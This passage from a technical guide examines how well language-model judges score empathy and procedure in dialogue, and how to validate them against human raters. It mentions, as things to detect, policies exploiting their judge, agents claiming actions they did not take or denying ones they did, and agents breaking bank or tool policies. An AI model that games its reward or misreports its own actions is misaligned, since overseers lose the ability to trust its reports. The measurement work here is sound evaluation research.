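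Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means complete agreement. The annotators reached 0.69 on the reasoning steps and 0.56 on the replies. About a quarter of the step labels are "False", so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 62% of the time. A kappa of 0.69 therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 88% of steps. The figure for replies is slightly inflated because the researchers calculated it after dropping the comparisons on which no two annotators agreed.

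The reply labels also measure how human a reply sounds, so a judge trained on them will reward sounding human as well as being helpful. Annotators had instructions to prefer replies that sounded as human as possible, and one annotator rated two replies equally good partly because it was hard to tell which one a machine might have written.

### How verdicts become points

The trained judge, UnifiReward, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. It works in four rounds. In the first three, it receives one reasoning step at a time and answers "True" or "False". In the fourth, it compares the policy's reply with a reference reply and picks one of the annotators' four options. The training program shuffles the order of the two replies so that the judge can't favour a position.

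| What the judge or program finds | Points |
|---|---|
| Each reasoning step judged "True" | 0.5 |
| A reply at least as good as the reference | 0.5 |
| All three steps and the reply present | 1 |

The maximum score is 3 points, before a separate adjustment for repetitive outputs. The reply is the only part the person reads, but it accounts for only one-sixth of the maximum. A policy can reason correctly, write a worse reply than the reference, and still score 2.5. Once the policy has learned the format, every attempt gets the format point, so that point no longer affects the comparison within a GRPO group. The reply then accounts for a quarter of the points that can differ between attempts.

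Wang and colleagues have one model judge everything in a single pass because separate judges can contradict each other. For example, one judge might approve a plan to comfort the person while another gives the highest score to a reply full of practical advice. On 1,000 sampled outputs, UnifiReward produced fewer such contradictions than a pair of separate judges, and training took 8.8% longer. However, GPT-4o identified the contradictions, and the same study shows that it is a poor judge of this kind of reasoning.

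### Most wrong steps got past GPT-4o

On the 563 test dialogues, Wang and colleagues measured how many of the wrong steps each judge caught and how often it chose the same option as the annotators when comparing replies.

| Judge | Wrong history steps caught | Wrong emotion steps caught | Wrong strategy steps caught | Correct reply comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 6% | 4% | 11% | 52% |
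| Qwen3-VL, prompted | 19% | 19% | 23% | 51% |
| UnifiReward | 55% | 22% | 25% | 54% |
| UnifiReward with plain rewriting | 30% | 13% | 21% | 51% |
| UnifiReward with personality-based rewriting | 67% | 30% | 43% | 62% |

GPT-4o approved almost everything, yet its weighted F1 on the emotion step was 75.5, not far below the best trained judge's 81.2. For each label, "True" or "False", F1 combines *precision*, the share of the judge's verdicts with that label that are right, with *recall*, the share of cases truly belonging to that label that the judge finds. Weighted F1 averages the two labels' scores in proportion to how common each label is, so when errors are rare, missing them lowers the result only a little.

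Across the three steps, 25.5% of the labels are "False". A judge that always answered "True" would find no errors, so its F1 on the "False" cases would be 0. On the "True" cases, it would have a precision of 74.5% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 85.4. Its weighted average F1 would still be about 64 (0.745 × 85.4 + 0.255 × 0).

GPT-4o's 75.5 is higher than that mainly because errors are rarer on the emotion step. The published scores imply that about 18% of emotion steps are wrong, compared with about 42% of history steps. GPT-4o approves nearly everything, which lowers its score more when more steps are wrong. A judge that always answered "True" would get 74 on emotion but only 43 on history, where GPT-4o scored 47.

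The choice of judge would have a large effect on training. The policy receives a reward of 0.5 whenever the judge misses a wrong reading of someone's emotions. With GPT-4o as judge, a wrong reading would receive 0.48 on average and a correct one at most 0.50, so the policy would get almost no signal to improve. With the best trained judge, a wrong reading would receive 0.35 on average. That is far enough below 0.50 to be useful for training, even though the judge still misses seven out of ten wrong emotion steps.

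GPT-4o was at a disadvantage in this test because it had also written the steps. A model that misreads someone's feelings when it writes an analysis may well misread them again when it checks one. UnifiReward's prompt also forbids any explanation, whereas Mahan and colleagues' untrained judge did much better with written reasoning and a majority vote. The result is therefore stronger evidence against verdicts without reasoning than against prompted judges in general. A current model may also do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. A developer can't assume this, but a few hundred labelled turns would be enough to check it before training starts.

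The trained judge has a related weakness. It learned to recognise GPT-4o's errors, and the policy it later marks may make different ones.

### Why rewriting the conversations helped

Much of the best judge's accuracy came from how the researchers rewrote its training conversations. GPT-4o rated the speakers' communication styles for dominance, influence, steadiness and compliance. The researchers grouped similar profiles, then had GPT-4o rewrite each conversation in the style of another profile from the same group. This raised the share of history errors caught from 55% to 67%, while rewriting without a personality profile lowered it to 30%. All the versions trained on the same number of examples, so the improvement did not come from more data.

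Wang and colleagues suggest that plain rewriting gives every speaker GPT-4o's style. If GPT-4o makes a reserved person sound warm and talkative, a strategy that suited them before may no longer suit them, but the label stays the same. This is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

Combining the step judge and the reply judge made less difference. A judge trained only on the steps caught 55% of history errors, 20% of emotion errors and 21% of strategy errors, which is close to UnifiReward's results without rewriting.

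Accuracy on the reply comparison rose from 52% for GPT-4o to 62%, a smaller improvement than on the steps. Some of the remaining errors confuse a tie with a win, which doesn't affect the reward because the policy receives 0.5 for either.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

UnifiReward answers without giving reasons, so nobody can check why it approved a step. A judge that writes a critique is easier to inspect, but the critique can be flawed even when the verdict is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques of paired replies with critiques that people had written. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a specially trained judge with 7 billion parameters.

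In one of their examples, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly chooses the first answer, but its explanation is that both are factually correct and the first is better structured. The human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. The judge's reasoning would lead it to choose wrongly if the inaccurate answer were better organised.

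In another example, which concerns a message to a friend who has lost his job, the judge criticises "I'm so sorry to hear" as possibly too sombre and chooses a cheerful reply that tells the friend everything happens for a reason. The human critic objected that the cheerful reply minimises his pain. Wang, Wang and colleagues present this as a correct verdict with a trivial critique, but the human critic faulted the reply that the judge chose, so it looks more like a wrong verdict. Either way, a judge with this preference would be poorly suited to training models for emotional support.

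A judge often reaches the right verdict by luck because it has only two options. Suppose it understands 40% of the comparisons and guesses the rest. It will be right 70% of the time, and three in seven of its correct verdicts will be guesses. The same study found that correct answers rarely came from invalid reasoning in mathematics, where there are many possible answers. Many generative judges, including DeepSeek's, learn from a reward for the verdict alone, which reinforces a bad critique whenever the guess is right.

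In this study, a critique counted as flawed if it did not match the main points of the human one, so the figures may include some valid critiques that made different points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching and was 92% accurate on 49 hand-labelled cases, compared with 73% when it judged whether a critique was sound without seeing a human one.

### Training on human critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues changed the reward to address the problem. A correct verdict earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main points overlap enough with those of the human critique. A wrong verdict earns nothing, whatever the critique contains. Since few datasets include human critiques, the team trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without one, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus, apparently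 because the two parts of the data followed different reward rules.

The process reward improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the new judge's seven scores average 63.4%. The critiques also became more specific and more varied, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs instead of 1,633. They used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

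A small gain in benchmark accuracy can matter in training. The researchers used each judge to train a policy on general prompts, then had four other language models compare the policies' replies. The policy trained with the new judge won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, and its replies were shorter on average. The margin depended heavily on which model did the comparing, ranging from 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro to about 5.5 with Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

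None of this work covered turn-by-turn judging of conversations, but the method could be adapted. In *PEER*'s published examples, annotators explained their labels in short notes, for example that the conversation had already ended and needed no further questions. An empathy judge could learn from such notes as well as the labels.

### Learning to score single replies from pairs

Turn-by-turn judging needs a score for each reply. Hu and colleagues trained their judge, CE-RM, to give such scores without collecting any from humans. They started from a public set of 80,000 preference pairs and kept those that an untrained model often got wrong. After further checks, about 5,700 pairs remained for reinforcement learning.

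For each request, the judge writes four lists of criteria. With each list, it scores both the preferred and the rejected reply twice, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Suppose that, with one list, the preferred reply gets 7.5 and 6, and the rejected reply gets 6.5 and 5. The preferred reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 7.5 gets a reward of 1 because 7.5 is higher than both of the rejected reply's scores, while the one that gave 6 gets 0.5 because 6 is higher than only one of them. These rewards train the judge both to write useful criteria and to apply them.

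Training also made the scores more stable. When the judge wrote new criteria and scored the same reply again, the variance was 1.42 before training and 0.44 after, so the standard deviation fell from about 1.2 points to 0.7. Preliminary tests supported the half-point scale, since finer steps such as 0.1 often produced scores that the written evidence did not justify. This gives some support to Meituan's use of a coarse scale, although its three-mark scale is much coarser than half points.

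As a reward model, CE-RM raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on a creative-writing benchmark from 14.4 to 42.9. The policy scored 27.1 when trained with an older judge eight times CE-RM's size. These results come from single requests rather than conversations. CE-RM is also trained only to score one reply above another reply to the same request, so its scores may not be comparable across conversations. For example, the training doesn't teach it that a 7 for comforting a bereaved person should mean the same as a 7 for comforting someone who has failed an exam. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a small number of reliable human scores to calibrate the scale.

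### Judging what an agent says and when it speaks

In a spoken conversation, a sensible reply can still come at the wrong moment. In *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for systems that can listen and speak at the same time. The judge writes separate analyses of content and timing. Timing errors include cutting in while the user pauses for thought, falling silent when the user only says "uh-huh", and talking over a genuine interruption.

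The judge first learned to identify pauses, overlaps and speakers in recordings with a separate audio track for each person. It then learned to write the two analyses from examples by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was finally trained with GRPO on whether its overall score was correct. That score is a pass only if both content and timing are acceptable, so a policy trained on it alone would get the same fail for bad content as for bad timing. Chen and colleagues propose giving each analysis its own score. They have not yet used the judge to train a policy.

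The judge was 98.5% accurate on synthetic conversations like those in its training data, but only 77% accurate on 44 real conversations between people and machines. GPT-4o reached 68% on the same set, a difference of four conversations. Without the 389 real recordings in its training data, the judge's accuracy would have been 57%. More than 6,000 synthetic examples had not prepared it for real speech, and text judges that learn only from simulated customers may have the same problem.

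On 53 conversations between people, GPT-4o was more accurate than the new judge, at 92% compared with 87%. But the new judge had a higher macro F1, which gives the "pass" and "fail" labels equal weight, at 0.69 compared with 0.65. As in *PEER*, a judge can have high overall accuracy and still fail to find the less common kind of conversation.

### Exchanging one judge for another

The choice of judge model made little difference in *MICA*'experiments. *MICA* trained four policies with each of three judges: Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7. The instructions to the judges and the simulated help-seeker stayed essentially the same. For any one policy, the final score on the *EMPA* benchmark varied by at most 2.7 points between judges, and the policy with that largest difference had gained about 42 points from training.

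The researchers also had the three judges and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the same replies. Each judge estimated how far a reply had met the person's cognitive, affective and proactive needs, which gives three numbers that form a vector. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between any two judges was at least 0.78, although some judges consistently gave higher marks than others.

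That is less agreement than it sounds. If one judge gives a reply (1, 1, 1) and another gives it (1, 1, 0), they disagree about whether it helped the person to act at all, yet their similarity is 0.82. Judges can also reach a high similarity by giving nearly the same marks every time. In a 12-turn conversation published in the study, the judge gave (1, 1, 1) on 11 turns. Two judges that both did this would agree almost perfectly but reveal little about which replies were better.

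No human raters took part in this exchange, and the benchmark's final scores came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models trained on similar text and given the same instructions can make the same mistakes. In *PEER*, GPT-4o approved 96% of the emotion steps that annotators had marked wrong, and InternVL3.5 approved 92%. The two models must therefore have agreed with each other against the annotators on at least 87% of those steps. A developer who replaced one with the other would see almost the same marks and might conclude that the marks were reliable.

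## Checking the judge against human raters

Because models can share the same mistakes, a developer has to compare a judge's marks with human ones to find out how often it is wrong. This applies to trained judges such as UnifiReward as well as prompted ones. The comparison can rule out a judge that is unfit from the start, but it can't reveal problems that appear only once the policy starts to exploit the judge. Gao and colleagues report no comparison between human raters and the judge that marks each turn at Meituan, and they name judge bias as a limitation of their method, InteractCS-RL.

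### Choosing and labelling the turns

The developer first draws turns from conversations between the policy and the user simulator, and adds turns from real conversations if possible. A random sample shows how common each fault is, but it may contain too few bad turns to measure what share of them the judge catches. Measuring that share to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 bad turns. If one turn in ten is bad, raters have to label about 1,000 turns to find that many.

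Oversampling the turns that the judge has flagged takes less human rating. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow a bank's conduct rules, used 100 episodes for its human check, 50 flagged by at least one of two model judges and 50 flagged by neither.

A sample like this overstates the share of bad turns the judge catches unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 turns. Raters look at 50 flagged turns and find 40 bad ones, then look at 50 unflagged turns and find 5. Within the sample, the judge caught 40 of 45 bad turns, or 89%. But the 50 unflagged turns represent 9,500, of which about 950 are probably bad, and the 50 flagged turns represent 500, of which about 400 are bad. Across all 10,000 turns, the judge therefore caught about 400 of 1,350 bad ones, or 30%.

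At least two people should label each turn independently, using the judge's criteria and without seeing its marks. For procedure, they should record which rule applies as well as whether the reply breaks it. This shows when the judge has reached the right verdict by applying the wrong rule. *CompliBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of contact-centre dialogues, requires both the rule and the verdict at every agent turn. Some of its rules always apply, such as showing empathy. Others prescribe a sequence of steps for one kind of request, and others depend on a condition, such as transferring a customer who asks for a human.

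The raters also need the same information as the judge. In *The Harness Is the Model*, the human coder had to correct nine labels because the coding sheet left out an identity check that the bank's software had run. The corrections raised kappa from 0.75 to 0.90 for overclaiming, in which an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. A developer who corrects labels this way should also recheck the cases where judge and rater agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it.

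Meituan's judge sees the customer's hidden persona, so a thorough check would use two separate groups of human raters. One group would see the persona and check whether the judge applied the persona principle correctly. The other would rate, without seeing the persona, whether the reply was reasonable given what the agent knew.

### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa does for two raters what Fleiss' kappa does for a group. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of three language models with human annotators on 30 runs of AI agents from a test called ClawsBench. The published totals give this table:

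| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Committee found a violation | 1 | 2 |
| Committee found none | 4 | 23 |

The committee and the human raters agreed on 24 of 30 runs, or 80%. The committee flagged violations in 10% of runs and the raters in 16.7%, so by chance they would both flag 1.7% of runs and both pass 75%, for an expected agreement of 76.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.767) ÷ (1 − 0.767) = 0.14. A committee that never flagged a violation would have agreed with the raters on 25 runs, one more than the actual committee did.

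Marks on a scale need a measure that treats a near miss as less serious than a large error. *Weighted kappa* usually does this by squaring the differences:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

*Correlation* measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, whatever their average level:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

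Here x and y are the two marks for a turn, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. An invented five-turn example shows how the two measures can rank judges differently.

| | Raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Turn 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Turn 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Turn 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Turn 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average mark | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Correlation with raters | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
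| Weighted kappa with raters | | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Judge A scores the replies too high but ranks them correctly. Judge B has the right average but gets the order wrong within the two worst replies and within the two best. If these were five attempts in a GRPO group, judge A's scores would produce exactly the same advantages as the raters' scores, because GRPO's normalisation removes differences in level and spread. Judge B's scores would give the worst reply a higher advantage than the second worst. Correlation within a group is therefore more informative for training than weighted kappa, but the level of the scores also matters if there is a fixed pass mark.

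Any of these figures should be reported alongside the agreement between human raters. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, had six annotators label 90 replies, with two annotators per reply. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time. Its kappa with them was 0.71, within 0.05 of the annotators' kappa with each other, so it agreed with them about as well as another annotator would have. When human raters often disagree with each other, the developer should rewrite the criterion before attributing the disagreement to the judge.

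### Why missed faults matter more than overall agreement

Training discourages a fault only if the judge marks down bad turns more often than good ones. On ClawsBench, the committee flagged one of the five bad runs (20%) and two of the 25 good ones (8%). If each flag subtracted one point of reward, breaking a rule would lower the policy's reward by only 0.12 points on average, which the 80% agreement rate does not reflect.

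With only five violations, the committee's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. Outdated models don't explain the result, since the committee consisted of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The two human annotators had reached a kappa of 0.52 before they settled their disagreements.

A developer should report the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate together, separately for each fault, because a judge that flags every turn would catch all the bad ones but give the policy no useful training signal.

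### How well models judge empathy

The best evidence on empathy comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026). The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Each dataset has its own framework for judging empathy, with 21 questions across the four. Three communication experts, who all co-wrote the paper, and three language models each answered all of a framework's questions about the conversations from its dataset. The researchers also had ratings from crowd workers.

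Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The first two figures aren't quite comparable, because Gemini's marks were compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's marks. If the experts' errors are independent, a fourth expert of the same quality would score roughly 0.68 against that median. Gemini therefore seems somewhat less reliable than an expert and much more reliable than the crowd.

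Results varied by framework. Empathetic Dialogues asks for one overall rating of empathy, plus relevance and fluency, and on its three questions Gemini's average kappa with the experts was only 0.28, compared with 0.44 between experts. On the other three frameworks, Gemini averaged between 0.60 and 0.66. These include EPITOME, which covers the same three aspects of empathy as Ma and colleagues' classifiers. The differences between individual questions were larger still:

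| Question (framework) | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to elaborate (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring their experiences (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Giving practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
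| Overall empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Each figure for agreement between experts is the median of the three expert pairs. Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and least about whether a reply showed understanding. Rubrics like Huang and colleagues', which reward accurate understanding, therefore rely on the kind of judgment experts agreed about least. A criterion such as "asks what the withdrawal means to the parent" would be easier to check.

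Gemini was weakest at detecting when a reply dismissed someone's emotions, the fault that an emotional-support judge most needs to catch. Dismissive replies may have been rare in the 50 conversations, which would make kappa unstable, but the experts did much better on the same conversations.

Crowd workers can miss subtle dismissal. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's own trouble as something that happens to everyone. Only one of four crowd workers agreed. The other three said, respectively, that it was validating, encouraged elaboration and showed understanding. A developer who validated a judge against cheap crowd labels could therefore reject a good judge because the crowd workers were wrong.

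Kumar and colleagues also show how much the pass mark matters. In one comparison of expert and crowd ratings of whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on which point of the seven-point scale counted as a pass. The developer should therefore choose the pass mark before looking at the results.

### Harms that clinicians see and judges miss

For *COUNSELBENCH*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to evaluate answers to 100 real questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had four answers, one from a therapist on the forum and three from language models, and five professionals rated every answer. The professionals agreed well, with average values of Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, between 0.72 and 0.83. The researchers then gave the same answers and criteria to nine model judges.

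Most judges gave more favourable ratings than the professionals did, especially for factual accuracy. Every judge always gave the lowest possible score for toxicity, which here included dismissive and stigmatising language. The professionals' average toxicity scores were 2.56 out of 5 for the forum therapists and 1.78 for GPT-4. When the researchers asked the judges to pick out the harmful or incorrect sentences that at least two professionals had flagged, most judges found none.

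Li and colleagues also report that every judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals ranked Gemini last among the models. But the professionals' averages for the two were nearly equal, at 3.26 and 3.28, which weakens the evidence that the judges and professionals disagree.

In a second experiment, ten clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke specific faults, such as recommending medication, speculating about symptoms or sounding apathetic. Nine models answered the questions, and five other practitioners marked whether each answer contained the targeted fault. Eight model judges then did the same, given a definition and an example of each fault. Their accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%.

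The published rates imply that about 26% of the answers contained the fault. A judge that never reported the fault would have been right about 74% of the time, as often as the most accurate judge in the test. F1 separates the judges better. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both 70% accurate, but GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.35 and Claude had 0.50, the highest of the eight judges. The test used single answers, not conversations, and its newest judge was GPT-5.

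### Generous marks and noisy marks

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had four model judges and three experts with psychiatric training rate ten replies to each of 1,000 mental-health messages. All four judges overrated empathy, by 0.58 points (o4-mini) to 0.82 points (GPT-4o) on a five-point scale.

The judges still ranked the models that wrote the replies in much the same order as the experts did. The researchers measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is high when most of the variation in marks comes from real differences between the models. For empathy, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.91 when they ignored differences in the raters' average marks, and between 0.29 and 0.50 when they included those differences.

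Those figures compare averages over 1,000 conversations, whereas a judge used in training has to mark one reply at a time. On individual replies, GPT-4o's published mean squared error for empathy was 1.39. It marked 0.82 points higher than the experts on average, which accounts for 0.82² = 0.67 of that error. The remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.85 points. The same calculation gives between 0.88 and 0.90 for the other three judges. By comparison, the experts' average empathy marks for the best and worst models differed by only 0.98 points. Part of the error must come from the experts' own inconsistency, but a single mark from one of these judges is weak evidence of a small difference between two replies.

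Generous marking also does more harm than in the invented example of judge A, because the scale stops at 5. GPT-4o's average for empathy was 4.78, which with whole-number marks requires at least 77% of them to be 5s. If four replies to the same message each had a 77% chance of a 5, all four would tie at 5 more than a third of the time, and that group would give GRPO no training signal for empathy. A stricter description of the top mark would help more than subtracting a constant.

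The judges agreed poorly with the experts on safety, even on ranking, with agreement of 0.26 to 0.69. This is partly because the experts gave every model an average safety score of at least 4.46, so there was little difference between models to rank. Finding out whether a judge can spot the occasional unsafe reply requires a test with enough unsafe replies in it, like Li and colleagues'.

### When the rater was in the conversation

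Only the person who received a reply knows whether it felt empathetic, though an expert can say whether it follows good practice. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used 672 conversations in which people talked to a chatbot about work, writing or personal problems and then rated its empathy. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict those ratings. With a plain prompt, its predictions correlated at 0.28 with the users' ratings. The best prompt described signs of empathy and of its absence, and included similar conversations with their ratings. It raised the correlation to 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ratings. A reward model trained on the users' ratings reached 0.43.

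In another test, a GPT-4 judge classified the chatbot's messages as empathetic or not. Its labels matched the users' average empathy rating better than their rating on any single dimension. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that language models have a general understanding of empathy but a poor grasp of its separate dimensions. A simpler explanation is that averaging several ratings cancels some of the users' inconsistency and makes the result easier to predict. In either case, good agreement on a total score doesn't validate the cognitive, affective and proactive marks that go into it.

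Experts may be just as far from the user's experience. Kumar and colleagues found that, on six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the crowd agreed with the people seeking support more than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). They suspect that the crowd and the support seekers simply both rated generously. Even so, agreement with experts only tests a judge against professional standards, so developers who want to know whether users feel supported have to ask them.

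### Procedure has thinner evidence

Fewer studies address whether a judge can detect skipped steps, broken rules and contradictions. Several are small, and the raters are often the authors themselves. Many concern agents that use software tools to carry out tasks, a setting that may not resemble an ordinary service conversation.

Judges agree well with human raters when the question is narrow. *NC-Bench* (2026) tests basic conversational skills, such as repeating something when the user asks for it again. The judge only has to classify what the reply did, for example whether it repeated the earlier message, paraphrased it or answered something else. On 60 replies labelled by one person, two judges each agreed with that person on whether the reply passed, with a kappa of about 0.90. Classifying replies in this way is close to the judge's task under a procedure graph, which is to name the step.

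Broader questions gave mixed results. The following rates come from the published totals:

| What the judge looked for | Bad cases flagged | Good cases flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that lost their assigned role (*Echoing*, 2025) | 95% | 12% |
| Breaches of four policies (*PROBE*, 2026) | 90% | 73% |
| Violations on ClawsBench (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*) | 20% | 8% |

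In *Echoing* (2025), two language models talk to each other, and the judge looks for conversations in which one of them stops playing its assigned role. The judge was good at detecting this, which requires attention to the whole conversation. The human reviewers used the same prompt as the judge, so the comparison is fair, but it can't test whether the prompt describes the fault well.

*PROBE* (2026), which studies whether tool-using agents comply with policy, had the opposite problem from ClawsBench. Two authors labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. They found violations in 20% of the other 207, while the judge reported them in 77%. The judge missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms, so its kappa with the human labels was 0.08. On one policy classed as critical, every violation it reported was a false alarm. A model trained with this judge would lose reward for most of its correct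 replies. *PROBE* therefore uses exact rules checked by a program where it can.

*The Harness Is the Model* comes closest to testing for contradictions. In the typical case, an agent processes a credit withdrawal after the deadline, which breaks the bank's rules. The customer then asks for an exception, and the agent replies that the withdrawal period has expired. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes with a violation, both judges found that the agent had denied the action it had taken, and the more liberal judge found this in 41.3%. A judge needs the record of the agent's actions to catch this, because the reply looks correct on its own.

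The same study shows how a judge can penalise an agent for following instructions. When a transfer triggers a screening check, the bank's manual requires the agent to tell the customer that the transfer is under standard processing. The judges often labelled this statement misleading, and the researcher left those labels out. The wording was arguably misleading, but the bank had chosen it.

Long conversations may be harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with annotators on 200 cases involving coding agents. Agreement was strong on limited checks, such as whether the agent had used up resources, but weaker on whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log. Judging a customer service dialogue is similar when the score for the eighth turn depends on whether the customer gave her order number in the second.

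Task success and dialogue quality can also rank agents differently. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents on requests with follow-up questions. Its judge's kappa with human raters was 0.68 on task completion and 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality, but the rank correlation between the agents' task-completion and dialogue-quality scores was only 0.23. A judge could therefore rate dialogue quality accurately and still not show which policy is better at completing tasks.

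### Length, position and the judge's own style

A judge may favour longer replies, the reply it reads first, or writing that resembles its own. The agreement figures above don't separate these biases from other sources of error, so each bias needs its own test.

To test whether the judge favours longer replies, the developer can take replies that people have already marked, add a sentence to each that repeats part of it, and have the judge mark them again. Any rise in the marks shows a preference for length. This test is particularly important for emotional support, where Zhang, Zhan and colleagues warn of long, templated sympathy.

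When the judge compares two replies, their order affects its verdict. The developer can measure this effect by swapping the replies and counting how often the verdict changes. *PEER* shuffles the order, which keeps the effect from consistently favouring either reply but leaves noise in each verdict. A judge that scores one reply at a time avoids this problem. The order of its criteria might still influence its scores, but the developer can shuffle the criteria too.

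A judge's preference for its own style is harder to isolate, because its own replies may deserve their high marks. Badawi and colleagues left out each judge's marks for its own replies, so their results avoid this bias but don't show how large it is. Human marks make it possible to measure the bias. Suppose people give the replies of two models an average of 3.5 each, while the judge gives 4.4 to the model from its own family and 4.1 to the other. The judge scores both at least 0.6 points too high, and the extra 0.3 for the model from its own family suggests a preference for that family's style.

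Using several judges on the same conversations also shows which findings depend on the choice of judge. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) did this with six-turn conversations in which models had to respect a set of constraints. The effect of pressure on the models appeared with each judge, but the ranking of the models changed depending on the judge.

### What to check in Meituan's judge

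A program can check some of Meituan's rules without a judge. It can count the sentences in a reply and look up whether the agent has already offered a voucher. Using a program for these rules would remove two sources of error before anyone labels a turn.

Deciding whether compensation is warranted does need judgement, and false alarms would be harmful here because a single fault cuts the business-rules mark to 0%. A judge that raised false alarms as often as the one in *PROBE* would penalise the policy for most of its justified offers. Raters should also label skipping, stalling and ignoring errors separately. A judge might catch nearly every early voucher but miss most of the needless questions, and a single kappa for the stage principle would not show this difference.

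The three-mark scale needs a separate check. Raters may well disagree about the 50% mark, which is undefined, and if they do, no judge could be expected to apply it consistently. Coarse marks may also discard information. When Shayegani and colleagues limited GPT-4o to five possible scores, its average correlation with users' ratings was 0.235, compared with 0.324 when it could choose any number between 0 and 1. Those ratings were of whole conversations, so the result may not apply to single turns. Meituan could test this by having its judge mark the same labelled turns on both the three-mark scale and a continuous one.

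## Turning the judge's marks into a learning signal

A judge's marks change the policy only after the training program has converted them into advantages. The developer must decide how much weight to give a mark relative to the customer's final satisfaction, which turns to compare with one another, and whether to credit a reply for what happens after it. Published methods differ on these choices, so the same marks can make a reply more likely under one method and less likely under another.

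### Meituan's formula

In InteractCS-RL, Gao and colleagues give every turn a reward with three parts, then compare it with the rewards of other turns:

reward = outcome score + weighted judge marks − voucher penalty

advantage = (reward − mean reward of all turns) ÷ standard deviation of all turns' rewards

Every turn in the conversation receives the outcome score, which is the simulated customer's rescaled satisfaction at the end. Each of the judge's four marks counts as 0, 0.5 or 1 before weighting. The voucher penalty applies only to the turn in which the policy issues a voucher.

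Four attempts at a complaint give four scores to compare in ordinary GRPO, but this method scores each turn, so four attempts of six turns each give 24. Two turns in the same conversation can therefore receive advantages with opposite signs. The paper doesn't specify whether "all turns" means the attempts at one complaint or the whole training batch. If it means the whole batch, a turn with a hard-to-please customer tends to get a lower advantage, because her low satisfaction reduces the score however well the policy handled her.

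Pooling turns also requires a consistent scoring standard across them. Huang and colleagues don't need one because they compare only replies that share a rubric. Meituan pools openings with goodbyes, so a total of 0.75 has to represent about the same quality in both.

### How the voucher penalty rises

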